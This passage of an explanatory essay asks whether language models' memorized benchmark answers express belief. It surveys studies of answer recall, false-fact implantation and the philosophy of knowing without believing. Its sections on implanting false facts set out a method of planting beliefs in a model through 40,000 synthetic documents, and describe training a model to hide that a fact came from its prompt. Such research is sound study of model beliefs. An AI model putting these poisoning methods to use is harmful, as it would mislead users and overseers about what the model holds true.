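Between these limits, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel out. The net push is upwards below the lower limit and downwards above the upper one. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60, and the probability can reach both. For a token with a probability of 0.85, they are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this token never receives a net downward push. Tokens the model already strongly favours, such as the digits of a memorized answer, therefore become more likely even though the rewards carry no information about what is correct.

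Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) used this effect to look for where recall begins. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version retrained on rewards unrelated to good reasoning. They treated a problem as leaked if the original model got it wrong and the retrained one got it right.

On their account, layers 18 to 20 of the network's 28 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer, and the layers from 21 onwards adapt to the resulting signal. One example is a problem whose answer is 4, which the retrained model got right in some runs but not others. They translated the activity at each layer into the token it most strongly promoted. In a successful run, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and layer 23 then strongly promoted "4". In a failed run, layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 had been weaker and the model output "3", so a model can evidently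 have a stored answer and not give it.

Yan and colleagues then restored the original weights in layers 18 to 20, and accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98 to 86 percent. Doing the same to layers 21 and 22 lowered it by only 6 points. They also scaled the activity of ten selected neurons in layer 18 while the model was answering. Turning them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. On LiveMathBench, scaling neurons had no systematic effect.

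These results support the idea that the middle layers matter for recall, but they have several limitations. One is that Yan and colleagues selected neurons partly because those neurons favoured the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could help a model whether it was recalling the answer or calculating it. The lack of any pattern on LiveMathBench counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

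The way they identified leaked problems is also doubtful. By definition, the original model had got all the leaked problems wrong, yet it got 78 percent of those in MATH-500 right in the test of restored layers. Its success evidently depended on how the researchers ran it. Wu and colleagues found that the original model scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 in the official chat format and 72.2 percent without it. Retraining may therefore have taught the model to properly present some answers it could already produce, without changing what it recalled.

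The model also kept most of its right answers when the middle layers were restored, but replacing those layers' weights with random ones cut its accuracy to 34 percent, far below the original model's. If the layers only triggered recall of leaked answers, randomizing them shouldn't do so much damage. Yan and colleagues accept that the stored answers are partly spread over other layers, and claim only that the mechanism appears in models of the Qwen2.5 family. They found a similar pattern in a smaller model of that family, but Qwen3-8B showed it in only some of their tests. They also did not study how an ordinary model, without the strange retraining, comes to give a leaked answer.

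A more selective test used a probe to detect prompts that seemed to trigger the shortcut, and weakened the relevant neurons only for those prompts. The probe flagged 79 of 128 problems that the model had got right only after retraining, and none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With the neurons weakened, the model got 19 of the 79 wrong and still got 60 right. It may have worked those 60 out, or recalled them by a route that the intervention didn't block.

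### Computing one answer and giving another

Yan and colleagues describe recall as bypassing reasoning, but recall may not always work that way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found small models that worked out the right answer and then output a memorized wrong one.

One model was trained from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with 5 percent of the answers deliberately made wrong. For example, the training text gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the right one, so the model couldn't get any of the digits by adding. A model that reproduces 7143 must have memorized it, while a correct answer to a sum outside the training data must come from some general method.

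The model learned to add early in training, when it gave the right answers even to the corrupted sums, for which it had seen only wrong answers. Later it memorized those wrong answers but still added correctly on new sums. Du and colleagues then translated the activity at each layer into a digit, as Yan and colleagues did, to see what the model was computing when it recited a memorized answer. Just before the last layer, the activity translated to the first digit of the correct sum about half the time, and to the first digit of the memorized answer about a tenth of the time. At the last layer, it almost always translated to the memorized digit.

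A second task suggests that the correct sum played a part in the recall and wasn't just a by-product. Du and colleagues trained another model on invented facts, such as that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and on questions that combine two of them, such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. They again corrupted 5 percent of the answers. The model has to identify the person in the middle, here Drew, to answer a new question of this kind, but not to recite a memorized wrong name. Yet when the researchers removed the information about that person from the model's activity, the model also became substantially worse at reciting wrong names, though the damage was milder than for questions it had to reason out.

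So the models spread the memory of these answers over several parts of the input and over intermediate results of the general method, rather than storing them in anything like a table with one entry per question. In the addition model, memorizing a wrong sum involved slightly changing neurons that the model already used for adding. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. The model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is 7564, and the neuron's activity on that problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neuron activity from before the memorization, the model largely lost the wrong answers and still added well.

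These networks had four and eight layers, were not trained on ordinary text and could not write out their reasoning. They also memorized wrong answers, whereas leaked benchmark answers are mostly right. A large model that recites a right answer may use its general abilities either less or more than these networks did. Still, the experiment shows that a model that recalls an answer has not necessarily stopped computing.

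The addition model also helps clarify what the causal condition on expression requires. Suppose, generously, that its internal result amounted to a belief that 3012 + 2473 is 5485. If the memorized answer depends on the same computation, as the missing mentor suggests, that belief would be part of the cause of the output "7143". The output still wouldn't express the belief, because it gives a different answer.

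### Familiar questions and altered ones

Researchers seldom have a list of what a larger model memorized, so they check whether familiarity with a question correlates with answering it correctly. In the medical study *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve recent models only the answer options from 2,576 exam questions and had them reconstruct the questions. Another model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. The best model succeeded on 26.8 percent and the weakest on 9.3 percent.

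All twelve models did better on the questions they could reconstruct, averaging 88.4 percent accuracy against 81.0 percent on the rest. This gap nearly doubled, from 7.4 to 14.5 points, when the models had to answer without seeing the options, so familiarity with a question seems to help most when there are no options to recognise.

Nananukul and Kejriwal doubt that memorization explains most of the scores, though. Each model answered between 56 and 71 percent of the questions correctly but could not reconstruct them. The researchers also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. When only the larger model got a question right, it was less likely to be able to reconstruct that question than questions in general, by 6.5 points on average. If larger models did better because they had memorized more of the exam, they should have been more likely to reconstruct those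 questions.

Both arguments depend on reconstruction, which is only a rough sign of memory. A model may recall the answer to a leaked question but be unable to reconstruct the question from its options, for the same reason that a model trained on "A is B" often can't supply A when given B. Failure to reconstruct a question therefore doesn't show that the model hadn't memorized its answer. Successful reconstructions don't establish memorization either, because many could be good guesses from a distinctive set of options. Those that the judge accepted contained, on average, only 18.5 percent of the original question's words, with rarer words counting for more. Difficulty also complicates the comparison of larger and smaller models, since the questions that the smaller model gets wrong are probably harder than average, and models reconstruct harder questions less often anyway.

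Altered questions give more direct evidence because a remembered answer to the original is wrong for the altered version. *The Riddle Riddle* used 30 pairs of original and altered riddles, and links recall of a riddle to success on the original and failure on the altered version. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. The nine models averaged 84.9 percent on the originals and 50.7 percent on the altered riddles. A group of 100 people showed almost the reverse, with 50.5 percent on the originals and 80.5 percent on the altered riddles.

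Recall did not always lead a model astray. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word from their opening words, more than any other model, and each solved at least 96 percent of the originals. On the altered riddles, Claude scored 34.6 percent and Gemini 86.0 percent. Two models can evidently remember the same amount and differ greatly in whether they check what they remember against the question. (The researchers ran every model without extended reasoning, which might have helped Claude to check. The altered riddles also often end by asking how this is possible, which invites a search for a trick even from someone who has never heard the original.)

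All these findings concern particular answers from particular models, and recall can't explain everything that models get right. The altered riddles were new, so Gemini 3.1 Pro can hardly have recalled its answers to them, and nobody could have leaked the random arithmetic problems that the Qwen models solved. But a model that can work out new problems may still recall the answer to a well-known one.

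### Answers with two possible sources

Four hypothetical pupils answer "7" to the problem about 2²⁴. Ana remembers the 7 from a stolen answer key and writes it down. Ben has never seen the problem and counts the divisors of 24. Carla remembers the 7 but counts the divisors anyway, and would have written 8 if she had counted eight. Dev also remembers the 7 and adds working because the examiners expect it, but he would have written 7 whatever the working gave. Carla's and Dev's papers might be identical.

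Assume that those who count come to believe there are seven such numbers. Ben's answer expresses this belief. Carla's does too, because the causal condition requires only that the belief be part of why she gave the answer, and her memory can be another part. Dev may well believe it too, if he follows his own working, but his belief made no difference to what he wrote, as with the pupil who took a logic course and then wrote "A" from memory.

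Carla differs from Dev in that she would have followed her count over the remembered key if the two had disagreed. Removing either the key or the ability to count wouldn't reveal this difference, because an answer with two sufficient sources need not change when one is taken away. Both can count divisors, so without the key both would have written 7. If they had been unable to count, both would have fallen back on the key.

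When a question is altered, recalling the old answer and calculating a new one can give different results. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports a test of this on school-level arithmetic problems that models had answered correctly without writing any reasoning. The researchers changed one number in each problem and gave the models ten attempts. In English, the largest of the three models, R1-Qwen-32B, gave the old answer at least once on 32 percent of the problems without written reasoning and on 20 percent with it. The true figures for recall are lower, because the old answer was still right for about a tenth of the altered problems. When the researchers only reworded the problems, the model found the right answer to 81 percent without written reasoning and 99 percent with it.

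The model could therefore calculate an answer to most of these problems, and it did so more reliably when it had room to write. But a model that answers an altered problem correctly might still have used memory for the original, where memory gave the right result and nothing prompted it to check. It is more informative when a model repeats the old answer to an altered problem, because memory has then overridden whatever calculation the model made, and probably did the same with the original.

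To find out what produced the original answer, researchers have to keep the question the same and change something inside the model. Weakening the neurons involved in recall, as Yan and colleagues did, is a partial test. If the model no longer gives the answer, it was depending on recall. If it still gives the answer, it may have been calculating all along, or may have switched to calculating because recall had failed, as both Carla and Dev would.

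Changing an intermediate result would separate these cases. While the model is solving the problem about 2²⁴, researchers could replace its internal representation of the exponent 24 with one of 36, which has eight divisors greater than 1, changing nothing else. If the model then answered 8, its calculation produced the answer, as Carla's did. If it still answered 7, it was behaving like Ana or Dev. The replacement would have to leave the model's recognition of the problem intact, which may be difficult, because Du and colleagues found that memory and calculation can share the same intermediate results. Even if the model answered 8, whether it believed the result of its calculation would depend on what else it would use that result for.

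## Testing whether a stored answer works as a belief

An examiner could test whether a pupil believes that muscle is not a connective tissue by letting him choose between a dollar if the claim is true and a dollar if a coin lands heads. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets can reveal a language model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a pupil. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some way of marking sentences as true or false that the model uses to produce its output.

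They set four standards for counting such a representation as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the marks fit together. A sentence and its negation have opposite marks, a rewording has the same mark as the original, and combinations such as "p and q" have marks too.
- **Uniformity:** the marks take the same form across subjects, so a method that reads them for sentences about cities also works for sentences about numbers.
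- **Use:** the model relies on the marks to determine its output, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a stored answer works as a belief. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because properties of sentences besides truth are also coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe.

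Researchers can test whether a model uses its internal mark of a claim as true or false by changing the mark and checking whether the model's answers change. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to say whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark.

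These standards apply to a model's general way of representing truth, but they can also be applied to a stock of memorized answers. The stock would look accurate on the leaked test, so that test is a poor check of accuracy. It could also be uniform, if the model stored its letters for anatomy, logic and law in the same way, though it would be tracking the accepted letter rather than truth. It fails on coherence because an answer key has no entries for rewordings or negations. On use, the link from an item to its letter produces an output, but it doesn't combine with other information the way a belief about umbrellas combines with the news that it is raining.

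### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them or only repeat them. They measure "belief depth" by testing whether a model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents known truths.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Falsehoods suit this test because the model is unlikely to have learned them elsewhere. Nine of the 24 contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Five are subtler technical errors, five concern events before the end of the model's training data, and five concern later events.

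One of the nine is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 230°C and 175°C). The experiment with this claim went as follows:

1. The researchers started from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model thought up kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long.
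3. The researchers trained Llama on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped to stop it from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. To test use, they asked for things like code for a smart oven, advice on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on how long ovens last, and so on how hot they run.
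5. To test resistance, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
6. To test representation, they trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about other subjects and applied it to statements about baking. The implant passed if the probe classified the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

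Another language model judged whether each response in steps 4 and 5 matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses. They also implanted the claim in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering. In one transcript, it considered both temperatures, noted that 350°F was common advice, and settled on 450°F. Longer reasoning generally made little difference. Across the six facts in this test, the model switched between the false claim and the truth partway through its reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer.

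### Prompting, editing and training on documents

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with two methods that take less compute, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model follows a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with "450°F".

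| Method | Use in related tasks | Resistance to challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Strong, except for some facts that contradict basic knowledge | Weak | Looks true to an ordinary probe, but a stricter probe detects it |
| Direct editing | Weak | Weak | Usually doesn't look true |
| Varied documents | Strong, except for some facts that contradict basic knowledge | Strong, with the same exception | Looks true to an ordinary probe; the most plausible facts also pass the stricter one |

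One of the implanted false facts was that Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022, by 52 to 48 percent, to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters actually rejected it. When the researchers warned the models that they had been trained on something false, the prompted model and the edited model gave the real result. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed, along with the invented margin and some of the invented consequences.

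Direct editing did badly partly because it works on one short association at a time. To implant a whole story, the researchers had to break it into single sentences. If a sentence was too short, the model couldn't connect it with the others, and if it was too long, the edit attached the new information to the surrounding phrase instead of the subject.

The prompted model shows the risk of relying on a single measure. It used the false facts in its work, and the ordinary probe classified them as true, but the model often dropped them when asked what it really thought. Perhaps the probe detects whatever a model is currently treating as true, including claims it doesn't believe.

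For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true facts it had already learned. They trained a probe to separate false from true on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probes classified most of the false facts implanted through documents as false. The exceptions were all the false facts about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events. But a model could represent an implanted fact differently and still believe it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of this.

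Resistance to challenge supports attributing a belief only if the model takes the objection into account. A key memorizer would keep answering "B" however good the arguments against it, whereas Burge's patient gave up his belief about arthritis as soon as the doctor explained his mistake. The evidence that models take objections into account is mixed. In debates, the trained models often defended the false fact with details from their documents. But when the researchers pointed out conflicts with other facts about the world, the models often replied with vague remarks about the need for nuance. They conceded much more readily when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A belief should respond to evidence in this way, but the original model accepted a search result supporting the falsehood about as readily.

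### Why variety matters more than repetition

A benchmark item that leaks onto many websites appears repeatedly in nearly the same words. To see what variety adds, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description.

The paraphrases worked about as well as the varied documents on direct questions about the false fact, but the varied documents did much better on tasks that called for the fact indirectly. The researchers argue that variety forces the model to connect the fact with what it already knows. A model needs only the claim and a few ways of wording it to predict the next word of another paraphrase. When the text is an article on, say, replacing worn-out bakery ovens, it helps the model to use the claim even though nobody has asked about it.

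Alternatively, a model may do well on an indirect task because it has read something close to the answer, since a large and varied collection of documents will state many of a fact's consequences outright. This could account for some of the difference, but the study doesn't measure how much. It doesn't easily explain why models trained only on English documents expressed the false facts equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Those models had evidently retained more than English strings, though answering in another language is not the same as drawing a conclusion from a fact.

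Repetition can still be useful. In a separate comparison with the amount of training held fixed, using far fewer documents and repeating each more often did not weaken the more plausible facts. But the share of responses consistent with one implausible claim, about a supposed custom among programmers, fell from 80 to 50 percent when 2,000 documents replaced 40,000. Even those 2,000 documents were all different, rather than one sentence copied 2,000 times. The invented name pairs that a model learned by rote became usable only after further training gave the token between them a meaning.

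### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Models trained on false claims like this one, which contradict basic knowledge, also usually chose the truth when the researchers showed them full descriptions of the true and false versions side by side and asked which was right. The oven claim belongs to this group too, so the transcript in which Qwen defended 450°F may not be typical.

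A dispositionalist would say the gravity model showed only part of the pattern of belief in the false law, and an interpretationist would need one attribution for the physics problems and another for the criticism. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against the general explanation that models with implanted facts are only playing along until someone asks them directly. When they told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but tended to drop the fact when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. It was also quicker than the trained models to drop the less outlandish falsehoods when a false answer would have caused real harm.

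The researchers also labelled every training document as false. This weakened the implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could recognise the label when asked about it. A person who read 40,000 articles, each headed by a notice that it was fabricated, would have an obvious reason not to believe them. So the process that implants these facts isn't much like accepting testimony, even where its result resembles a belief.

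### Training a model to pass the test

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in tags before each document. They then gave it facts that had not appeared in training.

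The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. A model that writes "the provided facts state" is probably following an instruction. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average.

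This is impressive, but the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate started lower and reached only about 0.6 after 4,000 training facts. The models also withstood objections less well than models trained on documents about a single fact. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90 percent of the time, but its belief rate never rose above 0.2 because it usually mentioned the prompt. Adding short questions and answers to the training data didn't raise the belief rate, which fits what Slocum and colleagues found about variety.

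Sutradhar and Roger then added a second stage of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever mentioning the prompt, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose further and on some tests matched that of models trained on a single fact. But the reward was almost identical to the measure of belief. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt, without believing the fact any more than before. This objection doesn't apply directly to the 0.86, which comes from the first stage. A milder objection does apply, because the first stage taught the model to write as though whatever was between the tags were true.

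They therefore used a measure that they had not trained on. They translated activity in the models' middle layers into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact in the tags, but in the trained models they came up about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is better evidence than the belief rate after the second stage, though a model that had stopped assessing the tagged text at all might give the same result.

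Any fixed test of belief shares this experiment's difficulty, because developers can train a model on the test. Suppose an examiner suspects that a model has memorized the anatomy item and adds a follow-up question, whether muscle is a connective tissue. If that question and its answer also get into the training data, the model can memorize them too. Some models defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, so there is reason not to assume that a model that gives a few right answers would give many more.

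Training on a test can produce what the test is meant to detect, as when some pupils learn logic by practising on past papers. But examiners use a test as evidence about questions they didn't ask, and a model trained on the test may have acquired only the dispositions it measures. Some measures therefore have to stay out of the training, as the word count did, and preferably out of any published text that later models might learn from.

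### One hidden number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's responses to many different requests. For kidney disease, one of their three subjects, they gave nine models the profiles of 500 patients and asked each model for 16 responses per patient. Three were judgments of how likely the disease was, and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient was ill. The other subjects were the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and the results of social science experiments.

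They assume that behind the 16 responses to each case lies one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has the disease. For a decision a, where a = 1 means "yes", the formula is

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). This is 0 when x is one half, negative below that and positive above it. Each kind of decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to choose either option when logit(z) = −α/β.

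For instance, suppose α is 4.4 and β is 2 for the decision to screen. Then −α/β is −2.2, which corresponds to a z of about 10 percent. The formula gives a 7 percent chance that the model recommends screening if its degree of belief is 3 percent, and a 94 percent chance if it is 30 percent. A larger β would make the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three judgments of likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those models' responses. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing a second hidden number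 didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. One asked the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10 percent. In another, a missed case counted as nine times as bad as a needless screening, and a third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. In all three, the model should say "yes" if it thinks the probability is 10 percent or higher. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would accept the bet, but the strongest model treated the three almost alike. So a strong model's choices about imaginary bets do reveal something about its degree of belief, which somewhat weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking only inside the model.

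Smolin and Wilder leave open whether z is a belief. Their results also concern judgments more than stored answers. Every prompt about a patient included the full profile, so a model could respond consistently by making the same assessment again each time. In another test of two models, about half of the variation in repeated probability judgments about the same case depended on the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

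### A memorized "B" that predicts nothing else

The same method could be applied to a leaked test. In an invented example, the test has 100 two-option items, such as "Which of these is not a connective tissue, (A) cartilage or (B) muscle?" The key gives A for 50 items and B for the rest. For each item, z is the system's degree of belief that option B is correct. One of the 16 responses is the letter the system outputs for the original item. The other 15 are answers to questions about the subject that don't reprint the item, including whether muscle is a connective tissue, how likely that is, and whether to accept a bet on it.

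| | Key memorizer | Content reader |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs "B" when the key gives B | 100% | 95% |
| Outputs "B" when the key gives A | 0% | 5% |
| Bets that option B is correct when the key gives B | 60% | 95% |
| Bets that option B is correct when the key gives A | 60% | 5% |

The memorizer accepts 60 percent of the bets whichever letter it gives, simply because it tends to accept bets. Knowing its letter therefore doesn't help predict its bet. If the other 14 responses are equally unconnected with the letter, a z inferred from all 15 doesn't help predict whether the system will output "B". The best fit for the letter has α at 0 and β close to 0, so the formula gives "B" a probability of one half for every item. Concordance is 0.5, the same as guessing, although the memorizer has a perfect score on the test.

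For the content reader, z is about 0.95 on the items where the key gives B and about 0.05 on the rest. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula reduces to Pr(B) = z, so the other responses predict the letter correctly about 95 percent of the time.

The other 15 questions have to be about tissues. A pupil with the stolen key would confidently bet that the examiners will accept "B", and he would give the same verdict however the question was reworded. A single z would predict all of this well, but it would measure his belief about the string rather than about tissues.

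### An experiment on memorized answers

None of these three experimental lines tested memorized benchmark answers directly. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts through documents, Sutradhar and Roger supplied them in the prompt, and Smolin and Wilder asked about uncertain cases. Conversely, the researchers who found that a Qwen model could answer MATH-500 problems from partial text didn't examine what else it could do with those answers. An experiment that combined the two approaches could run like this:

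1. Researchers write several hundred multiple-choice items about invented facts that involve only familiar concepts, such as which of four people directed a film that doesn't exist. Nothing in the model's earlier training can have taught it the answers.
2. They train copies of one model on different material. The first copy sees each item many times with only the letter of its answer. The second sees varied documents that state the facts but never sees the items. The third sees both, and the fourth sees neither.
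3. They check that the first copy gives the right letters on the original items and that the fourth does no better than chance.
4. They ask every copy about each fact in some 16 ways, including negations, other languages, bets and practical tasks. Apart from one request for the letter, none of the prompts reprints the item. People who had no part in the training choose the questions, and a separate set asks about the answer key.
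5. For each copy, they infer z from the other responses and see how well it predicts the letter.

If the first copy gave the right letters but otherwise responded like the fourth, its letters would be memorized answers with no sign of belief in what they say. But because every item includes the options, a model trained only on letters might also learn which name goes with the film, and then it could answer some of the other questions. Memorized answers with no sign of belief would then be rarer than the argument from memorization might lead one to expect. The researchers would need to run these tests before any further training, since further training could give meaning to an answer the model had stored only as a string.

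The third copy would be the most like an ordinary model, which has often seen both a leaked item and other text on its subject. Its responses might fit a single z very well, but that wouldn't show why it output the letter. To find out, the researchers could alter its internal representation of the director, as with the exponent in the problem about 2²⁴. If its other responses changed and the letter stayed the same, the copy might well have believed the fact without expressing that belief in the letter.

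## Whether one can know an answer without believing it

Examiners usually want to find out what pupils know, not what they believe. But most philosophers hold that nobody can know that p without believing that p, a view called the entailment thesis. On this view, if reproducing a memorized answer expresses no belief, it expresses no knowledge either. The thesis's best-known critic, Colin Radford, described a man who gives correct answers from memory while thinking he is guessing.

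Moon's *Knowledge and Belief* sets out the main arguments that knowing something requires believing it. One is that whenever someone clearly knows something, such as that snow is white, they clearly believe it too. Jason Stanley pointed out that "He knows the butler did it, but he doesn't believe he did it" sounds inconsistent, and that adding "in fact, he believes it" to "He knows it" sounds redundant. People do say things like "Fred doesn't believe it. He knows it," but Keith Lehrer compared this to saying "That is not a house, it is a mansion." The speaker means that Fred doesn't merely believe it.

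### Radford's examinee

In *Knowledge—by Examples* (1966), Radford imagined that Tom offers to quiz Jean on English history. Jean went to a French-Canadian school and sincerely says that he knows no English history, but he reluctantly agrees. To his surprise, he gets a good many answers right. Asked when Elizabeth I died, he says "1603", though he feels he is guessing. Towards the end he vaguely recalls having studied some English history at school, as he in fact had. Radford argued roughly as follows:

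1. Jean's correct answers are no fluke, so he must once have learned the dates.
2. He can still produce them, so he hasn't forgotten them.
3. He therefore remembers that Elizabeth died in 1603, and whoever remembers this knows it.
4. During the quiz, he doesn't believe that Elizabeth died in 1603.
5. So he knows something that he doesn't believe.

Lehrer accepted that Jean "knows the correct answer" in one ordinary sense, but denied that Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603, because Jean doesn't know that his answer is correct. Radford would reject that inference, and its standard for knowledge seems too strict. A small child can know that it is raining without having a view on whether "It is raining" is the correct answer to a question.

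David Armstrong thought Radford's case too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. Radford replied in 1988 that it might be perfectly clear, and that his critics had learned their definition of knowledge from too narrow a range of examples. If so, people with no training in philosophy should be more likely to agree with him.

### What people say about Kate

*Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) tested this on passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. In its version of the case, Kate has revised the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. During the exam, she is waiting for the date to come back to her when the teacher announces that one minute is left. She panics, can't recall anything, tells herself she will have to guess, and writes "1603". Thirty people said whether Kate knew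 that Elizabeth died in 1603, and thirty others said whether she believed it. The table gives the percentages who said yes for this story and four others.

| Story | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics and writes the right date | 87 | 37 |
| Ben, lost in his music, drives towards a bridge he has read is closed | 67 | 50 |
| Juliet says athletes are as capable as her other students but treats them as less intelligent | 63 | 23 |
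| Jamie has just seen a film about aliens hatching in taps, and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83 | 30 |
| Tim has ample evidence that his wife is cheating but won't admit it | 87 | 67 |

The differences for Kate, Juliet and Jamie were statistically significant. But the result for Kate depended heavily on the verb. When the question was whether she "thinks" that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 percent said yes. (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "think" to mean something like "guess".)

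Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern by developing Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. Someone can know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate has the date stored and can draw on it, but at that moment she has little tendency to do so.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate does believe the answer. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought that someone consciously endorses, from dispositional belief, information that is available to the mind for endorsement. Knowledge can't require occurrent belief, since people know that 7 + 5 = 12 while they are asleep. Kate has the dispositional belief, but her panic hides it, just as packaging can keep a fragile glass from breaking when someone drops the box.

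They first asked the same people both questions about Kate. Of 35 people, 18 said she knew but didn't believe, which supports Radford. They then reworded the second question to ask whether she still believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind". With this wording, 28 of 46 people said she both knew and believed, and only 9 said she knew without believing.

This rewording comes close to supplying the answer, because it defines belief as something Kate already has in the story. A subtler version kept the plain question but added Dave, who had studied as hard as Kate and was sleeping through the exam. People first said whether the sleeping Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. Of the 53 people asked, 25 then said that Kate both knew and believed it, and 10 agreed with Radford that she knew it without believing it. So a reminder that people have beliefs in their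 sleep is enough to change the most common answer.

Rose and Schaffer also think that the stored date leads Kate to write "1603". If they are right, her answer expresses a belief in the causal sense, even though she thinks she is guessing. A speaker's impression of guessing would then be a poor test of whether an answer expresses belief.

### A dog, a cash register and thin belief

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, looked for cases in which nothing like panic hides a belief. In one, a border collie called Cassie barks four times when asked what 2 + 2 is, and nine times for 4 + 5. In another, Karen's parents have taught her that the earth doesn't go round the sun. She still believes this at university, but answers "true" in a physics exam when asked whether the earth revolves around the sun. Twenty-eight percent of people said that Cassie knows but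 doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and 46 percent said that Karen knows but doesn't believe that the earth revolves around the sun.

A third case was a cash register that had rung up a customer's total of $42.73. People who said the register knew the total were less likely to say it believed the total was $42.73. Murray and colleagues conclude that knowledge, unlike belief, doesn't require mental assent, which a cash register can't give.

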